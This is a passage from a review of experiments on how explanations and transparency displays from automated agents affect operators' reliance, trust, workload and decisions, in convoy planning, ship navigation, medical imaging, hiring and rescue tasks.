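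This explanation is plausible, but individual results varied widely around the averages. Of the 12 people who made all 18 decisions correctly, six were in the group that saw the report's age. That group also contained most of the people who were shown a reason for the advice and still accepted more than half of the wrong advice. Seeing the report's age may have helped some participants and confused others, but the researchers did not test how participants used it.

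The researchers also looked for complacency in decision times, assuming that people think less when they decide quickly. Decisions took about eight seconds on average in every group, so reading the reason did not slow participants down. Participants given the short reason accepted wrong advice least often, but they were the fastest when they did accept it, taking 6.1 seconds compared with 8.0 for those given no reason. Decision speed is therefore a poor guide to complacency in this task.

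Participants who saw the short reason gave RoboLeader the lowest average trust rating, 54.4 out of 84, compared with 58.6 for those who saw no reason and 61.6 for those who saw the reason and the report's age. Only the difference between the two groups that saw reasons was significant (p = 0.029). The group with the lowest average trust also caught the most errors by RoboLeader, which was wrong a third of the time. Choosing a message by its trust rating would have favored the longest one, but operators who saw it accepted more than twice as many wrong recommendations as those who saw only the short reason.

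### More knowledge and more needless rejections

In the other convoy experiment, the map marked hazards on both the original route and the proposed alternative. RoboLeader's reasons were also longer, listing every hazard and its weight in the recommendation, such as high for a possible bomb and low for fog.

These reasons made no significant difference to how often participants accepted wrong advice, rejected right advice or chose the correct route, possibly because participants could already judge the routes for themselves. Even without reasons, they rejected five of the six wrong recommendations, so there were few errors left to prevent.

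Participants had much more room to improve on correct advice. Those who were not shown the agent's reasons rejected 3.75 of the 12 correct recommendations on average, compared with 0.85 in the experiment where participants knew less. The weights could have shown them why the agent rated the alternative as safer, but participants who saw the weights rejected just as much correct advice.

In the groups given no reasons, wrong acceptances fell from 3.25 in one experiment to about 1 in the other, where participants knew more about the surroundings. Wright and colleagues call this strong evidence that such knowledge reduces complacency, which is true if complacency means accepting wrong advice. But participants who knew more also accepted fewer of RoboLeader's 18 recommendations overall, about 9 compared with about 14, and made slightly fewer correct decisions. They seem to have become less willing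 to follow the agent in general, not better at spotting its errors. The comparison is only suggestive, since weighing hazards on two routes is also a harder task.

The evidence that seeing reasons affects complacency-prone people differently is weak. In the experiment with more information, participants whom a questionnaire had classed as less prone to complacency rejected more wrong advice than the others when they saw reasons, but not when they didn't. However, the direct test of whether reasons changed this gap was not significant, and only five of the 20 people who saw the reasons without the reports' ages were classed as less prone to complacency.

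### Ratings and eye measurements of workload

In *Agent Reasoning Transparency's Effect on Operator Workload*, Wright, Chen and colleagues (2016) report that when participants had limited information about the routes, their workload ratings on the NASA-TLX questionnaire fell slightly as RoboLeader explained more. The researchers had expected workload to rise. Physiological measures did not match the ratings.

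The fuller 2017 report suggests this disagreement is minor, because the groups did not differ significantly in pupil diameter, gaze duration or overall workload ratings. The eye-tracking data came from only 12 people in each group. Average pupil diameter was smaller with the longest message (3.46 mm) than without a reason (3.71 mm), which would suggest less mental effort. But participants given the short reason rested their gaze longest on each point (289 milliseconds, compared with about 265 in the other groups), which can indicate deeper processing.

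The 2016 paper also concludes that the ambiguous information increased effort. The effort ratings in the 2017 report do not support this. They averaged 76 out of 100 without a reason, 71 with the short reason and 72 with the longest message.

When participants had information about both routes, those who saw reasons had a significantly smaller average pupil diameter (p = 0.045), but the groups did not differ significantly in how often they shifted their gaze, how long it rested on each point or how they rated their overall workload. The smaller pupils may mean that the reasons saved some mental effort, but one borderline result among several measures is weak evidence. Still, nothing in either experiment suggests that reading the reasons made the work much harder.

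### Trust in a robot that operators only watched

The convoy experiments recorded both trust ratings and participants' decisions, so the two can be compared. *Agent Transparency for an Autonomous Squad Member* (Boyce, Chen and colleagues, 2015) collected trust ratings but no such decisions. It tested an early display for a robot that accompanies an infantry squad. Forty-five college students, in three groups of 15, watched the robot's icon follow a fixed path across a map and answered questions about it.

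All the students saw coloured icons showing the condition of the robot's sensors, battery, mechanical parts and communications. The middle group also saw regions on the map that helped or hindered the robot, such as a green zone for smooth ground or a red one for radio jamming. The third group saw those regions too, along with a forecast of the robot's resources at the end of the route and faded symbols for uncertain information.

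Trust rose only in the middle group. On a questionnaire with a maximum of 77 points, that group's average score rose from 57.2 before the task to 60.7 afterwards. The average fell from 54.6 to 52.7 in the group with the simplest display and from 61.5 to 60.1 in the group with the fullest. The changes differed significantly between the groups overall (p = 0.045).

There is only weak evidence that operators like reasons but are put off by forecasts and uncertainty. No comparison between individual groups was significant, and another questionnaire about trust in robots showed no difference in how the groups' ratings changed (p = 0.68). The students with the fullest display had also started with the highest trust, and they ended with almost the same trust as the middle group. Fifteen people per group is too few to treat such small shifts as a pattern.

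The middle group's increase in trust also came without a clear gain in understanding. Some questions were about the hazard regions, which students with the simplest display could not see. On four questions that all students could answer from their displays, the three groups scored 78%, 78% and 76%. Since the students had no recommendations to accept or reject, the study cannot show whether more trust would have led them to rely on the robot at the right times.

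### Explaining a ship's collision-avoidance aid

Operators can also get instructions on how an agent works before they start. Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025), in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, studied such instructions with 72 psychology students, who steered a simulated ship away from another vessel. A scripted agent called Caskade recommended turning left, turning right or staying on course, and it gave the wrong direction in 4 of the 32 scenarios that required a turn. The students knew that Caskade was imperfect but not how often it was wrong.

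The researchers had taught the students a navigation rule: turn right and pass behind the other ship. When a left turn was better overall, Caskade recommended breaking the rule. The students had learned before the task that Caskade considered safety, efficiency and the navigation rules, so a student who saw a left-turn recommendation could infer that Caskade had taken the rule into account and found a good reason to break it.

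Pharmer and colleagues compared the results with those of an earlier study of an aid that did not consider the rules. They report that compliance (how often people followed the advice) rose from 66% to 72% for turns, and from 48% to 61% for correct left-turn recommendations. They credit the increase to the more transparent instructions.

The comparison cannot isolate the effect of the instructions, because Caskade's algorithm had also changed and the two studies used separate samples of students. The size of the increase is also uncertain, because the paper reports left-turn compliance in the earlier study as 48% in the results and 63% in the introduction. If 63% is correct, compliance did not rise.

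The students were also poor at telling good advice from bad. They followed 72% of the correct turn recommendations and 68% of the wrong ones. The instructions gave them a reason to respect Caskade's judgement in general, but no way to check a particular recommendation. But people in the earlier study followed 85% of the wrong recommendations, so the higher compliance did not come from blind acceptance.

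In another experiment, the researchers randomly assigned 56 students to see Caskade's recommendations alone or with a number showing its confidence. This was a fairer test of transparency because both groups got the same advice. This time, Caskade was wrong in 8 of the 32 scenarios that required a turn.

| | No confidence number | Confidence number | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right advice followed | 74.5% | 76.2% | 0.58 |
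| Wrong advice followed | 51.3% | 60.6% | 0.27 |
| Trust (out of 10) | 8.1 | 7.2 | 0.23 |

The number made no significant difference to compliance, trust or the distance between the ships. On average, people followed more wrong advice and had slightly less trust with the number, but the experiment was too small to establish either change.

The design of the number may explain why it was of so little use. Caskade was right on all the easy problems, 73% of the moderate ones and 59% of the hard ones. The numbers on the screen ranged only from 65% to 80%, so they were too low for the easy problems and too high for the hard ones. Even on a hard problem, Caskade was more likely to be right than wrong, so a low number gave the students no reason to reject the advice unless they could see a fault in it themselves.

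The students did follow fewer recommendations as the problems got harder, from 81% on easy problems to 73% on moderate ones and 64% on hard ones. The researchers had expected people to rely on the aid more when a problem was hard. The students received a score after every scenario, and they may have learned from it that Caskade made more mistakes when the ships' paths were difficult to judge.

The students would still have done better to follow Caskade every time, which would have given the correct manoeuvre in 24 of the 32 scenarios. Based on the acceptance rates, students in either group could have been correct in at most about 22, even if they had chosen the correct manoeuvre every time they rejected wrong advice. This is because they rejected more good advice than bad.

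Students who trusted Caskade more also tended to follow it more, but differences in trust accounted for only 20% to 45% of the differences in compliance. These percentages are the squares of the correlations, which were 0.45 in the experiment on instructions, and 0.59 and 0.67 in the two groups of the experiment on confidence.

### Highlights on medical images

In medical imaging, the explanation is often laid over the scan itself. A saliency map, for example, colours the parts of a scan that most influenced an AI model's output. If the model has diagnosed pneumonia from a bright patch in the lung, the map highlights that patch so the doctor can look there. But the map doesn't show whether the model interpreted the patch correctly, and it may make a false diagnosis more convincing because a highlighted area looks like a finding.

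*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour et al., 2023) tested whether such maps would alert clinicians to a biased model. The study gave 457 US clinicians case descriptions and chest X-rays of patients with acute respiratory failure. Some of the AI predictions came from deliberately biased models, such as one that tended to diagnose pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over.

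Clinicians diagnosed 73% of the cases correctly on their own. A standard model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 points when they also saw maps of the parts of the image it relied on. A biased model lowered their accuracy by 11.3 points without the maps and by 9.1 points with them, a difference that was not significant. The maps could have shown clinicians that the biased model was relying on irrelevant parts of the image, but few seem to have noticed.

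*Care to Explain?* (Prinster et al., 2024) tested two kinds of explanation on 220 physicians who read chest X-rays: marking the suspicious area on the patient's own image, or showing a similar image from another patient. When the AI advice was right, physicians were correct 92.8% of the time with the marked area and 85.3% with the comparison image. When the advice was wrong, they were correct only 23.6% of the time with the marked area and 26.1% with the comparison image. Marking the area made it easier for physicians to accept right advice, but neither explanation protected them from wrong advice.

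Saliency maps may also add little accuracy beyond what the AI's prediction provides. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% without AI, 87.7% with an AI prediction and 88.5% when they also had a saliency map. The last increase was not significant and amounts to one more scan read correctly for every five surgeons. The surgeons always saw the map last, so that gain could have come from another look at the scan.

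The review rated only eight studies, 15.7% of those it assessed, as having a low risk of bias. Several of the eight measured opinions. In one, 97 clinicians rated a type of saliency map highly for trust and understandability. In another, researchers randomly assigned 118 people without medical expertise to one of three types of explanation. Understanding, trust and satisfaction were highest in the group that saw counterfactuals, which show how an image would have to change for the model to reach a different diagnosis. These ratings are useful for choosing a display that people will accept, but they do not show whether the display helps people notice a wrong diagnosis.

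In some experiments, the AI's advice is always correct, so anything that makes participants agree with it more often also makes them more accurate. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports one such experiment, a 2024 pilot study with clinicians. In such a study, a persuasive explanation with no useful content could appear to improve diagnosis. The paper notes that agreeing with incorrect advice has different implications and recommends research on AI errors.

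### Knowledge that only the person has

People often have to overrule an AI system because they have knowledge it lacks. *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (Chen, Gao and Liang, 2025) tested how an AI system's written reasoning affects people's use of such knowledge. The explanations were only text, so the results may not apply to visual overlays on an image or map. But the experiment was large (752 participants) and used a real language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, instead of a scripted agent.

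Participants acted as hiring managers and predicted whether each job candidate had been hired. They could study ten past decisions and earned 7.5 cents for every correct answer. In the first 20 rounds, participants and the AI system saw ratings of the candidate's education and experience. In the next 20, participants also saw a rating of how well the candidate's personality fitted the job. This was the most important of the three factors, and the researchers told participants that the system did not have this rating.

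In each round, participants made their own prediction, saw the AI's recommendation and then gave a final answer. One group saw only a message that the AI was thinking. Another read a brief version of its reasoning, and a third read a longer version that reached the same conclusion in three different ways.

| | No reasoning | Brief reasoning | Long reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers that agreed with the AI, same information | 88.7% | 90.0% | 90.7% |
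| Final answers that agreed with the AI, participant knew more | 77.3% | 81.3% | 81.7% |
| Gain in accuracy from the extra knowledge | 18.2 points | 16.2 points | 15.0 points |

All the groups agreed with the system less often once they had information it lacked, and their accuracy improved considerably. However, participants who read the reasoning changed their behaviour less and gained less from the extra information (p = 0.042 for the brief version and p = 0.002 for the long one). The researchers call the higher agreement "trust", but it measures reliance. The length of the reasoning did not affect agreement, which suggests that participants responded more to the presence of an argument than to its details.

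The lower gain somewhat overstates the harm. The gain is accuracy in the second 20 rounds minus accuracy in the first 20, so it shrinks if people do worse in the later rounds or better in the earlier ones. Chen, Gao and Liang report that reading the reasoning modestly improved accuracy when people and the system had the same information, since the system was then the better judge. Part of the lower gain therefore comes from a better start. The higher agreement in the later rounds is more direct evidence that the reasoning held people back from using what they knew.

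These results seem to conflict with the vehicle-planning experiment by Mercado and colleagues, in which operators also had information that the agent lacked but made better decisions when they saw its reasoning. One possible explanation is that the vehicle operators learned from the display that the agent had overlooked the commander's instruction. The hiring participants already knew what the system had left out, so seeing its reasoning didn't help them find the gap.

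The type of knowledge may also matter. An instruction to keep quiet can rule out a noisy drone, and a message that a road is clear can refute a warning about a bomb. But a personality rating of 4 out of 5 does not refute an argument based on education and experience, so participants had to decide how much weight to give the rating. A fluent argument for the opposite conclusion may have led them to give it too little.

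## What the display costs in workload, attention and time

Checking an agent's reasoning takes the operator's time and attention away from the task. A display may still be worthwhile if it saves the operator other work.

### How an overlay could overload an operator

Suppose an operator is watching a drone's camera feed for people on the ground while an agent steers the drone. A panel beside the feed shows the agent's reason for each turn, and the operator has to look away from the feed to read it. If the operator looks at the panel for 2 seconds out of every 10, anyone who appears during a glance and stays visible for 3 seconds will still be there when the operator looks back. But about one in ten of the people who are visible for only 1 second will appear and disappear during a single glance.

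Drawing the reasons on top of the feed would shorten operators' glances, but the marks could cover a person or make one harder to pick out from the clutter.

The operator also has to check the reason. If the panel gives "low battery" as the cause of a turn, the operator has to remember that while finding the battery level, estimating the distance left to fly and recalling what the commander said about the route. The agent may turn again before the check is finished, forcing the operator to start over or give up.

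Several theories predict that a display will add to operators' workload and take up their attention and time. Daniel Kahneman's *Attention and Effort* (1973) describes attention as a limited supply that a person divides among tasks. Christopher Wickens's multiple resource theory holds that two tasks interfere most when they need the same kind of resource, such as the eyes. Compared with a spoken message, a written panel should therefore disrupt the search of a camera feed more and a radio conversation less.

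Cognitive load theory, which John Sweller introduced in 1988 to explain how people learn, separates the difficulty of the material from the difficulty added by poor presentation. When related facts appear in different places, people spend effort combining them. In the drone example, a panel showing the reason and the battery level side by side would be easier to use than one showing only the reason, despite containing more information.

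### How an overlay could save effort

Without an explanation, an operator may have to work out why a drone turned or keep watching it in case something is wrong. In *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2025) drew on Wickens's theory to predict that transparency would reduce workload, because operators who can see what a system is monitoring have less need to keep checking it. Operators also don't need to remember information they can read from the screen, as Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022) point out in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*.

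Whether the display saves time overall depends on how often operators need it:

average time saved per decision = (share of decisions on which the display replaces other work × time that work takes) − reading time

Suppose an operator spends 2 seconds reading the panel on every decision, and working out the agent's reason without it takes 10 seconds. If the operator would otherwise have to work out the reason on 30% of decisions, the panel saves an average of 3 − 2 = 1 second per decision. If the operator can usually guess the reason and would have to work it out on only 10% of decisions, the panel adds an average of 2 − 1 = 1 second per decision. The expert builders in Minecraft may have been in the second position.

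The calculation does not include the quality of the decisions. The panel saves no work for operators who would have accepted the agent's advice without thinking, so reading it can only add time, though they may be the people who most need to slow down.

### Why workload ratings can stay flat

In the missile-defence game, workload ratings hardly changed, even with the overlay that made players miss more often. One possible reason for such a result is that people ignore the display, so it takes them no effort. In one of the cooking experiments, several players did not notice the text explanations until the later sessions.

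People can also keep their workload steady by neglecting another part of the task. This may have happened in one of Skraaning and Jamieson's nuclear control room experiments. *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (2019) describes how licensed operators supervised an agent that was starting up a simulated plant. In one condition, two extra displays showed the agent's past and current actions, its progress through the start-up sequence and any alerts. Van de Merwe and colleagues report that the operators rated their workload about the same with the extra displays, but detected fewer deviations in the plant's processes and verified system information less often. The ratings could have stayed about the same because the operators gave up some monitoring to make time for the displays, or because the displays made monitoring seem less necessary.

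Ratings given after a session can miss a short period of overload, so Vogl and colleagues also asked for a workload rating from 1 to 10 every 30 seconds, which gives 20 ratings in a ten-minute session. But averaging these ratings can also hide a short overload. If someone gives two ratings of 9 during a minute of overload and 18 ratings of 5 the rest of the time, the average is only 5.4. To find that minute, researchers would have to look at the individual ratings and at any prompts the person didn't answer.

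Workload can also rise while performance stays the same. Vogl and colleagues adapt a 1996 model by de Waard in which people perform well across a middle range of demand and worse when demand is too low or too high. Within that range, a display could use up an operator's spare capacity, and performance would drop only when the task became harder.

### What other measures add

Eye tracking shows whether operators look at a display and what they look at less often as a result. Mental effort is harder to infer from eye movements. In one study reviewed by Van de Merwe and colleagues, people watched a robot that accompanied an infantry squad, and their gaze rested longer on each point when the display contained more symbols. The reviewers treat this as a sign of higher workload, but a long gaze could also mean that the viewer found the symbols interesting or useful. Another study in the review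 found no such change in gaze duration.

Pupils widen with mental effort, but they also shrink in bright light, so a bright new panel could make a task look easier than it is. To allow for this, Vogl and colleagues recorded each person's pupils at rest for two and a half minutes with the panel on screen and two and a half minutes without it.

A second task can show how much attention the operator has to spare. For example, operators might have to press a button whenever a light comes on. If they respond more slowly with an overlay, the overlay has probably taken attention from the light. In one of the robot studies that van de Merwe and colleagues reviewed, participants also had to look for threats in the surroundings. The fuller display made little difference to how accurately they detected them, which is some evidence that it did not take much attention. However, a second task adds to the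 workload it is meant to measure, and people may neglect it because they consider the main task more important.

Response times are the easiest of these measures to collect. Gegoff and colleagues note that most studies have found that transparency speeds up decisions or leaves their speed unchanged, although the ship navigators needed longer to understand the system when the display included its reasoning. A display adds reading time but can save the operator other work. If a decision takes 16 seconds with a panel and 18 without, the operator may have spent 4 seconds reading and saved 6 seconds of arithmetic. Those 4 seconds still matter if the operator was supposed to be watching something else.

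### Army aviators with and without an explanatory panel

Vogl and colleagues combined most of these measures in an experiment with 24 US Army aviators, who averaged about 2,600 flight hours. The aviators did four tasks at once on a computer. They pressed buttons when warning lights came on, followed radio instructions, used a joystick to keep a moving circle on a target, and switched pumps to maintain the fuel level in two tanks.

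An automated system could take over any of the tasks. It estimated the aviator's workload from a model of the tasks in progress. It was meant to take over a task when the estimate was too high and hand it back when the estimate was too low. The researchers set the system to score about 80% to 85% on each task, which is similar to a novice's scores or slightly better.

Each aviator completed four ten-minute sessions. In two, a panel showed the estimated workload and the thresholds at which the system would act, and gave the aviator some control over how the system made its decisions. In the other two, the aviator saw only the switches for automating each task. With each display, the system switched the automation on and off by itself in one session and only suggested changes to the aviator in the other.

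The researchers conclude that the panel increased workload and made the aviators worse at multitasking, monitoring the warning lights and predicting what would happen next. They recommend hiding such information by default during demanding phases of flight. But the averages in their table mostly suggest the opposite. The version of the table below combines the two sessions with each display and removes the minus signs that the researchers added to some scores.

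| Measure | Without panel | With panel | Significant difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NASA-TLX workload (0 to 100) | 61.4 | 61.0 | No |
| Workload rating during the task (1 to 10) | 5.2 | 5.3 | No |
| Multitasking efficiency | 0.63 | 0.80 | Yes |
| Warning-light score | 65.2 | 67.5 | Yes |
| Joystick score | 79.3 | 79.6 | No |
| Comprehension questions (0 to 1) | 0.78 | 0.70 | Yes |
| Prediction questions (0 to 1) | 0.29 | 0.63 | Yes |
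| How often the gaze returned to the joystick task | 3.6 | 2.9 | Yes |

The minus signs probably caused the confusion. The researchers reversed every performance score so that a higher number would always mean more workload. Warning-light scores of 67.6 and 63.8 became −67.6 and −63.8. The researchers seem to have read −63.8 as the better score because it is higher, but it represents worse performance. They also misreport the direction of the difference in prediction scores, even though they did not reverse those scores.

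Their main statistical test also cannot show that the panel increased workload. They condensed ten measures into fewer components and found a significant difference between the displays (p = 0.002). But the sign of a component is arbitrary, so the test does not show which display was more demanding. The workload ratings, pupil size and heart measures did not differ significantly between the displays.

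The aviators looked back at the joystick and fuel tasks less often with the panel, as one would expect if it drew their eyes away. Their scores on those tasks did not change significantly. They also did worse on comprehension questions, such as which tasks the system had automated. The drop was largest, from 0.70 to 0.57, when the system took over tasks by itself.

The improvement in multitasking efficiency is extremely large compared with the changes in the individual task scores, so the researchers should check how the software calculated it. The panel also gave the aviators both more control and more information, and any benefit could have come from either. The experiment is therefore weak evidence for adding such a panel and even weaker evidence for hiding one.

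### A clearer cost in a Mars landing task

Srivastava, Lilly and Feigh (2023), in *Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems*, found a more convincing increase in workload. Participants recruited online played a commander deciding whether to land a probe on Mars. They studied six charts of a proposed landing path and made an initial decision, which they could change after seeing a scripted AI adviser's recommendation. The adviser was always right for 90 participants and right 60% of the time for another 90.

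Some participants saw only the charts. Others first saw three screens about the satellites, the weather and the angle of entry, and judged whether conditions were safe. Some of them also had to answer a question about each screen. The screens described the situation, so the experiment tested the burden of additional facts rather than that of an explanation of the adviser's reasoning.

With the unreliable adviser, people who saw the screens reported more effort (F = 3.57, p ≈ 0.03) and more mental demand (F = 6.54, p ≈ 0.002). Their frustration and ratings of their own performance did not change significantly.

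The extra work seems to have been worthwhile. The adviser failed in certain weather conditions, which participants could recognise only if they had seen the weather. When it was wrong, people who had seen the screens were significantly less likely to agree with it in their final decision (p = 0.0006). Their agreement fell towards 40%, so they still accepted many of its errors. When the adviser was always right, the screens also made people's initial decisions more accurate.

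However, more effort did not always lead to better decisions. Half of the participants had to mark each of the six charts as "Good", "Bad" or "Maybe". They tended to report more mental demand and frustration than those who only looked at the charts, but did not perform significantly better.

The experiment probably overstates the workload of reading a display, because the participants without the screens skipped a whole stage of the task. It may also understate the harm that the added work could do elsewhere, because participants had no time limit and nothing else to watch. In the Australian vehicle task, Tatasciore and Loft found that a tighter deadline raised workload ratings and made decisions less accurate.

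### What the reviews found

Because experiments differ widely in their tasks and displays, researchers have tried to combine their results. Reviews by Bhaskara in 2017 and by Bhaskara, Skinner and Loft in 2020 each covered five studies. According to van de Merwe and colleagues, the later review found emerging evidence that transparency helps people use automation accurately. It also found that transparency might increase workload, based on pupil size in a single study. More information did not consistently improve performance.

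Van de Merwe and colleagues searched three databases for experiments published between 2000 and January 2021 that were relevant to safety-critical work. They screened 1,575 articles and kept 17, about half of them military. In six of the 17, participants responded to an agent's proposals. In five, they supervised an agent and could intervene, and in the other six they only watched it.

Only two of the 17 studies found that transparency increased workload. One was the robot study with the longer gazes. In the other, the increase came mainly from the NASA-TLX rating for physical demand, perhaps because participants had more text to read. The remaining studies that reported workload found no change or a reduction. The reviewers conclude that transparency shows promise for improving situation awareness and performance without adding to workload, at least when people respond to proposals or supervise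 an agent.

This conclusion rests on counting how many experiments found a significant difference, which can hide a real increase in workload. Suppose a display increases workload by half a standard deviation, a moderate amount. An experiment with 20 people in each of two groups would detect that increase only about a third of the time. The other two-thirds of such experiments would miss it and be counted as evidence that the display doesn't increase workload. The experiments in the review had between 10 and 176 participants, and 12 of the 17 used people without expertise in the task.

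### Why the meta-analyses disagree

A meta-analysis avoids this problem by combining effect sizes instead of counting significant results. The largest on this topic is Sargent, Walters and Wickens's *Meta-analysis Qualifying and Quantifying the Benefits of Automation Transparency* (2023). Rajabiyazdi (2023), in *How Machine Learning Transparency Affects Decision Making*, counts 81 studies in it, but describes its statistical conclusions as partial and its basis for comparing studies as unspecified. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* cites it more favourably, along with the reviews by Bhaskara and van de Merwe, to support the view that transparency can improve automation use and have other benefits.

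Rajabiyazdi reached a more sceptical conclusion in *Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency*. The search found 46 eligible experiments, of which 30 measured task performance and 24 measured workload. The experiments differed so much that Rajabiyazdi grouped them by how much information the more transparent display added. One analysis combined ten studies of task performance, but these were not enough to conclude that transparency improves performance on average in comparable studies.

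Transparency may still have an effect. Rajabiyazdi converted each result to Cohen's d, the difference between two conditions divided by the standard deviation, and used a method that allows the true effect to vary from study to study. Suppose the average of ten studies is d = 0.3, a small benefit, with a standard error of 0.2. The 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.1 to 0.7, so the average effect could be zero or fairly large.

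A designer also needs to know how much the effect varies between displays. If the true effects in this invented example have a standard deviation of 0.5, the likely range of effects for a new display is much wider, from about −0.9 to 1.5. A new display could therefore do considerable harm or help a great deal, even if the average effect is positive.

The reviews and meta-analyses also cover different outcomes and comparisons. Rajabiyazdi pooled only task performance, so the analysis provides no evidence for or against the finding by van de Merwe and colleagues that workload seldom rises. Its method also allowed comparisons in which the fuller display adds just one type of information. All the studies in the review by van de Merwe and colleagues increased the information step by step, often adding reasons, predictions and uncertainty. A display with all of these could help even if adding only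 one usually makes little difference.

Publication bias could make transparency look better than it is, because researchers may be less likely to publish experiments in which a display did not help. Rajabiyazdi had not yet assessed this risk or the quality of the studies, and could not include many experiments because their results were not reported in enough detail.

Tatasciore and colleagues' pooled analysis of the Australian vehicle experiments is newer but much narrower. They gave more weight to the more precise results and, unlike Rajabiyazdi, included workload. They left one experiment out of the workload analysis because it mixed the two displays in the same block of missions.

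| Source | Studies | Method | Result for workload | Result for performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van de Merwe and colleagues | 17 | Narrative review | Two studies found an increase | Promising but mixed |
| Rajabiyazdi | 10 in the analysis described here | Meta-analysis | Not pooled | No reliable average improvement |
| Tatasciore and colleagues | 6 (5 for workload) | Pooled results from one research group | Lower | Better, because people accepted more correct advice |

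The vehicle experiments agree partly because they used nearly the same task and a similar display. The display does arithmetic for the operator, so the drop in workload is unsurprising. Other displays explain an agent without replacing any of the operator's work. Rajabiyazdi tested such explanations with 24 chemical engineering students, who used a machine-learning model's predictions to judge the condition of parts in a hydraulic system. The explanations were a graph of the measurements that most influenced the prediction, a set of decision rules, or both. Rajabiyazdi found no evidence that they improved the students' performance, reliance or trust, or that they reduced workload.

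## How the form and timing of the display change the result

Designers can make an explanation less demanding without removing it. They can draw it where the operator is already looking, lengthen it only for hard decisions, save it for a break, or ask the operator a question about it. Researchers have tested all of these to some extent, but much of the newer evidence comes from written explanations and may not apply to graphics.

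### Guidance drawn on the surroundings

In augmented reality, a headset adds graphics to the wearer's view of the real world. *Spatially-Grounded Communication for Mental Model Alignment in Human-Robot Teams* (Luebbers, 2024) argues that this saves people from switching to another screen and gives them and the robot a shared context. In one study from the thesis, first published with Tabrez and Hayes in 2022, a person and a robot search an area together, and an algorithm picks suggestions that should reduce uncertainty about what the area contains. The study covers the two types of guidance that Daronnat and colleagues compared in the missile-defence game.

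Suppose a person and a drone are searching a warehouse for a lost toolbox. Prescriptive guidance could be an arrow on the floor pointing to the next aisle to search. Descriptive guidance could colour each aisle by how likely it is to contain the toolbox. The arrow leaves the searcher less to work out, but someone who sees the colours can combine them with other knowledge, for example that a colleague has already checked the most promising aisle. The colours also show what the drone has learned about the warehouse, so they add information as well as explaining the suggestion.

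Luebbers reports that communication tied to places in the surroundings improved objective and subjective measures of team performance. But in another experiment in the thesis, in which people assembled blocks near a robot, some did not comply with headset graphics that marked an area as the robot's.

Luebbers also suggests adjusting the guidance to the robot's confidence, so that people accept confident advice with little effort and think harder about the rest. This would save effort only if the robot's confidence were accurate. If the robot were confident but wrong, the display would discourage people from checking its advice when they needed to. Signalling low confidence can also cause problems. In the Australian vehicle task, labels that did so led people to reject more right advice as well as more wrong advice.

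### Fuller explanations for uncertain diagnoses

*Are Explanations Helpful Under Uncertainty?* (Dutta, Josan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether longer explanations are more useful for harder decisions. Participants diagnosed faults in a simulated spacecraft with the help of an AI agent called Daphne. In one session, Daphne described in words how likely each diagnosis was, and in the other it gave numerical likelihoods and detailed justifications. Each session included fairly certain and highly uncertain diagnoses.

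Participants did worse when the diagnosis was uncertain, and the fuller explanations helped them especially in those cases. Suppose the oxygen reading in a cabin is falling, and the agent rates both a leak and a faulty sensor as "likely". The operator has no basis for choosing between them. A fuller explanation might give the leak a probability of 48% and the faulty sensor 45%, and add that a leak would also lower the total pressure. The operator then knows that the two causes are almost equally likely and that checking the total pressure could help distinguish them. If the probability of a leak were 95%, the word "likely" might have been enough.

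The fuller version added both numbers and justifications, so either could have caused the improvement. Dutta and colleagues also kept the level of explanation the same throughout each session, so a natural next step is to test a display that switches to the fuller version only for uncertain cases.

People may not prefer the explanation that helps them most. In *Comprehensive Evaluation of Explanation Types in a Spaceflight-Relevant Human-Autonomy Teaming Task*, Boyer, Robinson and colleagues (2026) compared types of explanation in a spaceflight simulator. They measured preference alongside performance, workload, trust and situation awareness, which lets researchers check whether the most popular display is also the most useful.

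### Showing people how a robot rates them

Centeio Jorge, Dumitrescu and colleagues at Delft University of Technology varied both the form and the timing of a display in *How Should Your Artificial Teammate Tell You How Much It Trusts You?* (2025). They had 120 people each carry out a ten-minute rescue mission with a virtual robot called RescueBot. Each pair searched rooms, cleared obstacles and carried six victims to safety.

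RescueBot followed fixed rules. It kept scores for its partner's competence and willingness, and could use them to decide, for example, whether to clear stones alone instead of waiting for help. The scores started at 0 and changed by 0.1, 0.2 or 0.4 at a time. A false report about a victim lowered both scores, by 0.4 if the report was about a critically injured victim and by 0.2 if it was about a mildly injured one.

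One group never saw these scores, although RescueBot still sent messages about its own actions. The other five groups each saw the scores in a different way. In the table, "n.s." means the result did not differ significantly from that of the group without scores.

| Display | Trust in RescueBot (1 to 5) | Satisfaction (1 to 5) | RescueBot's score for competence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No scores | 3.66 | 3.79 | 0.66 |
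| Live text with reasons | 4.12 | 4.41 | 0.80 |
| Live chart without reasons | n.s. | n.s. | 0.80 |
| Live charts with reasons | 4.24 | 4.31 | n.s. |
| Occasional text summary with reasons | 4.09 | 4.51 | n.s. |
| Occasional charts with reasons | 4.10 | 4.28 | 0.82 |

The researchers conclude that explaining the scores improved trust and satisfaction, while showing them without explanation did not. But no two of the five displays produced significantly different results, so the experiment does not establish that the explanations caused the improvement. The charts with and without reasons also had different designs. One used coloured bars and faces to show a score for each task, and the other plotted the overall score over time.

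The form and timing of the display made little difference. Average trust was slightly higher with charts than with text, and average satisfaction was slightly higher with text. The charts with reasons also showed text when participants pointed at them, so the experiment did not compare pictures alone with words alone. A different student developed each display, so the displays differed in other ways too.

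Centeio Jorge and colleagues do not report correcting for multiple comparisons. If each group had 20 people, a Bonferroni correction for all 15 pairs of groups would leave only three significant differences: higher trust with the live charts with reasons, and higher satisfaction with each of the two text displays.

The rise in competence is also hard to interpret because RescueBot did the scoring. It raised a participant's score when they announced which room they would search. Someone who read this could earn a better score by announcing every search, without rescuing victims any faster. Most scores were high, so the displays mostly showed participants favorable ratings. People might react differently to a robot that rated them poorly.

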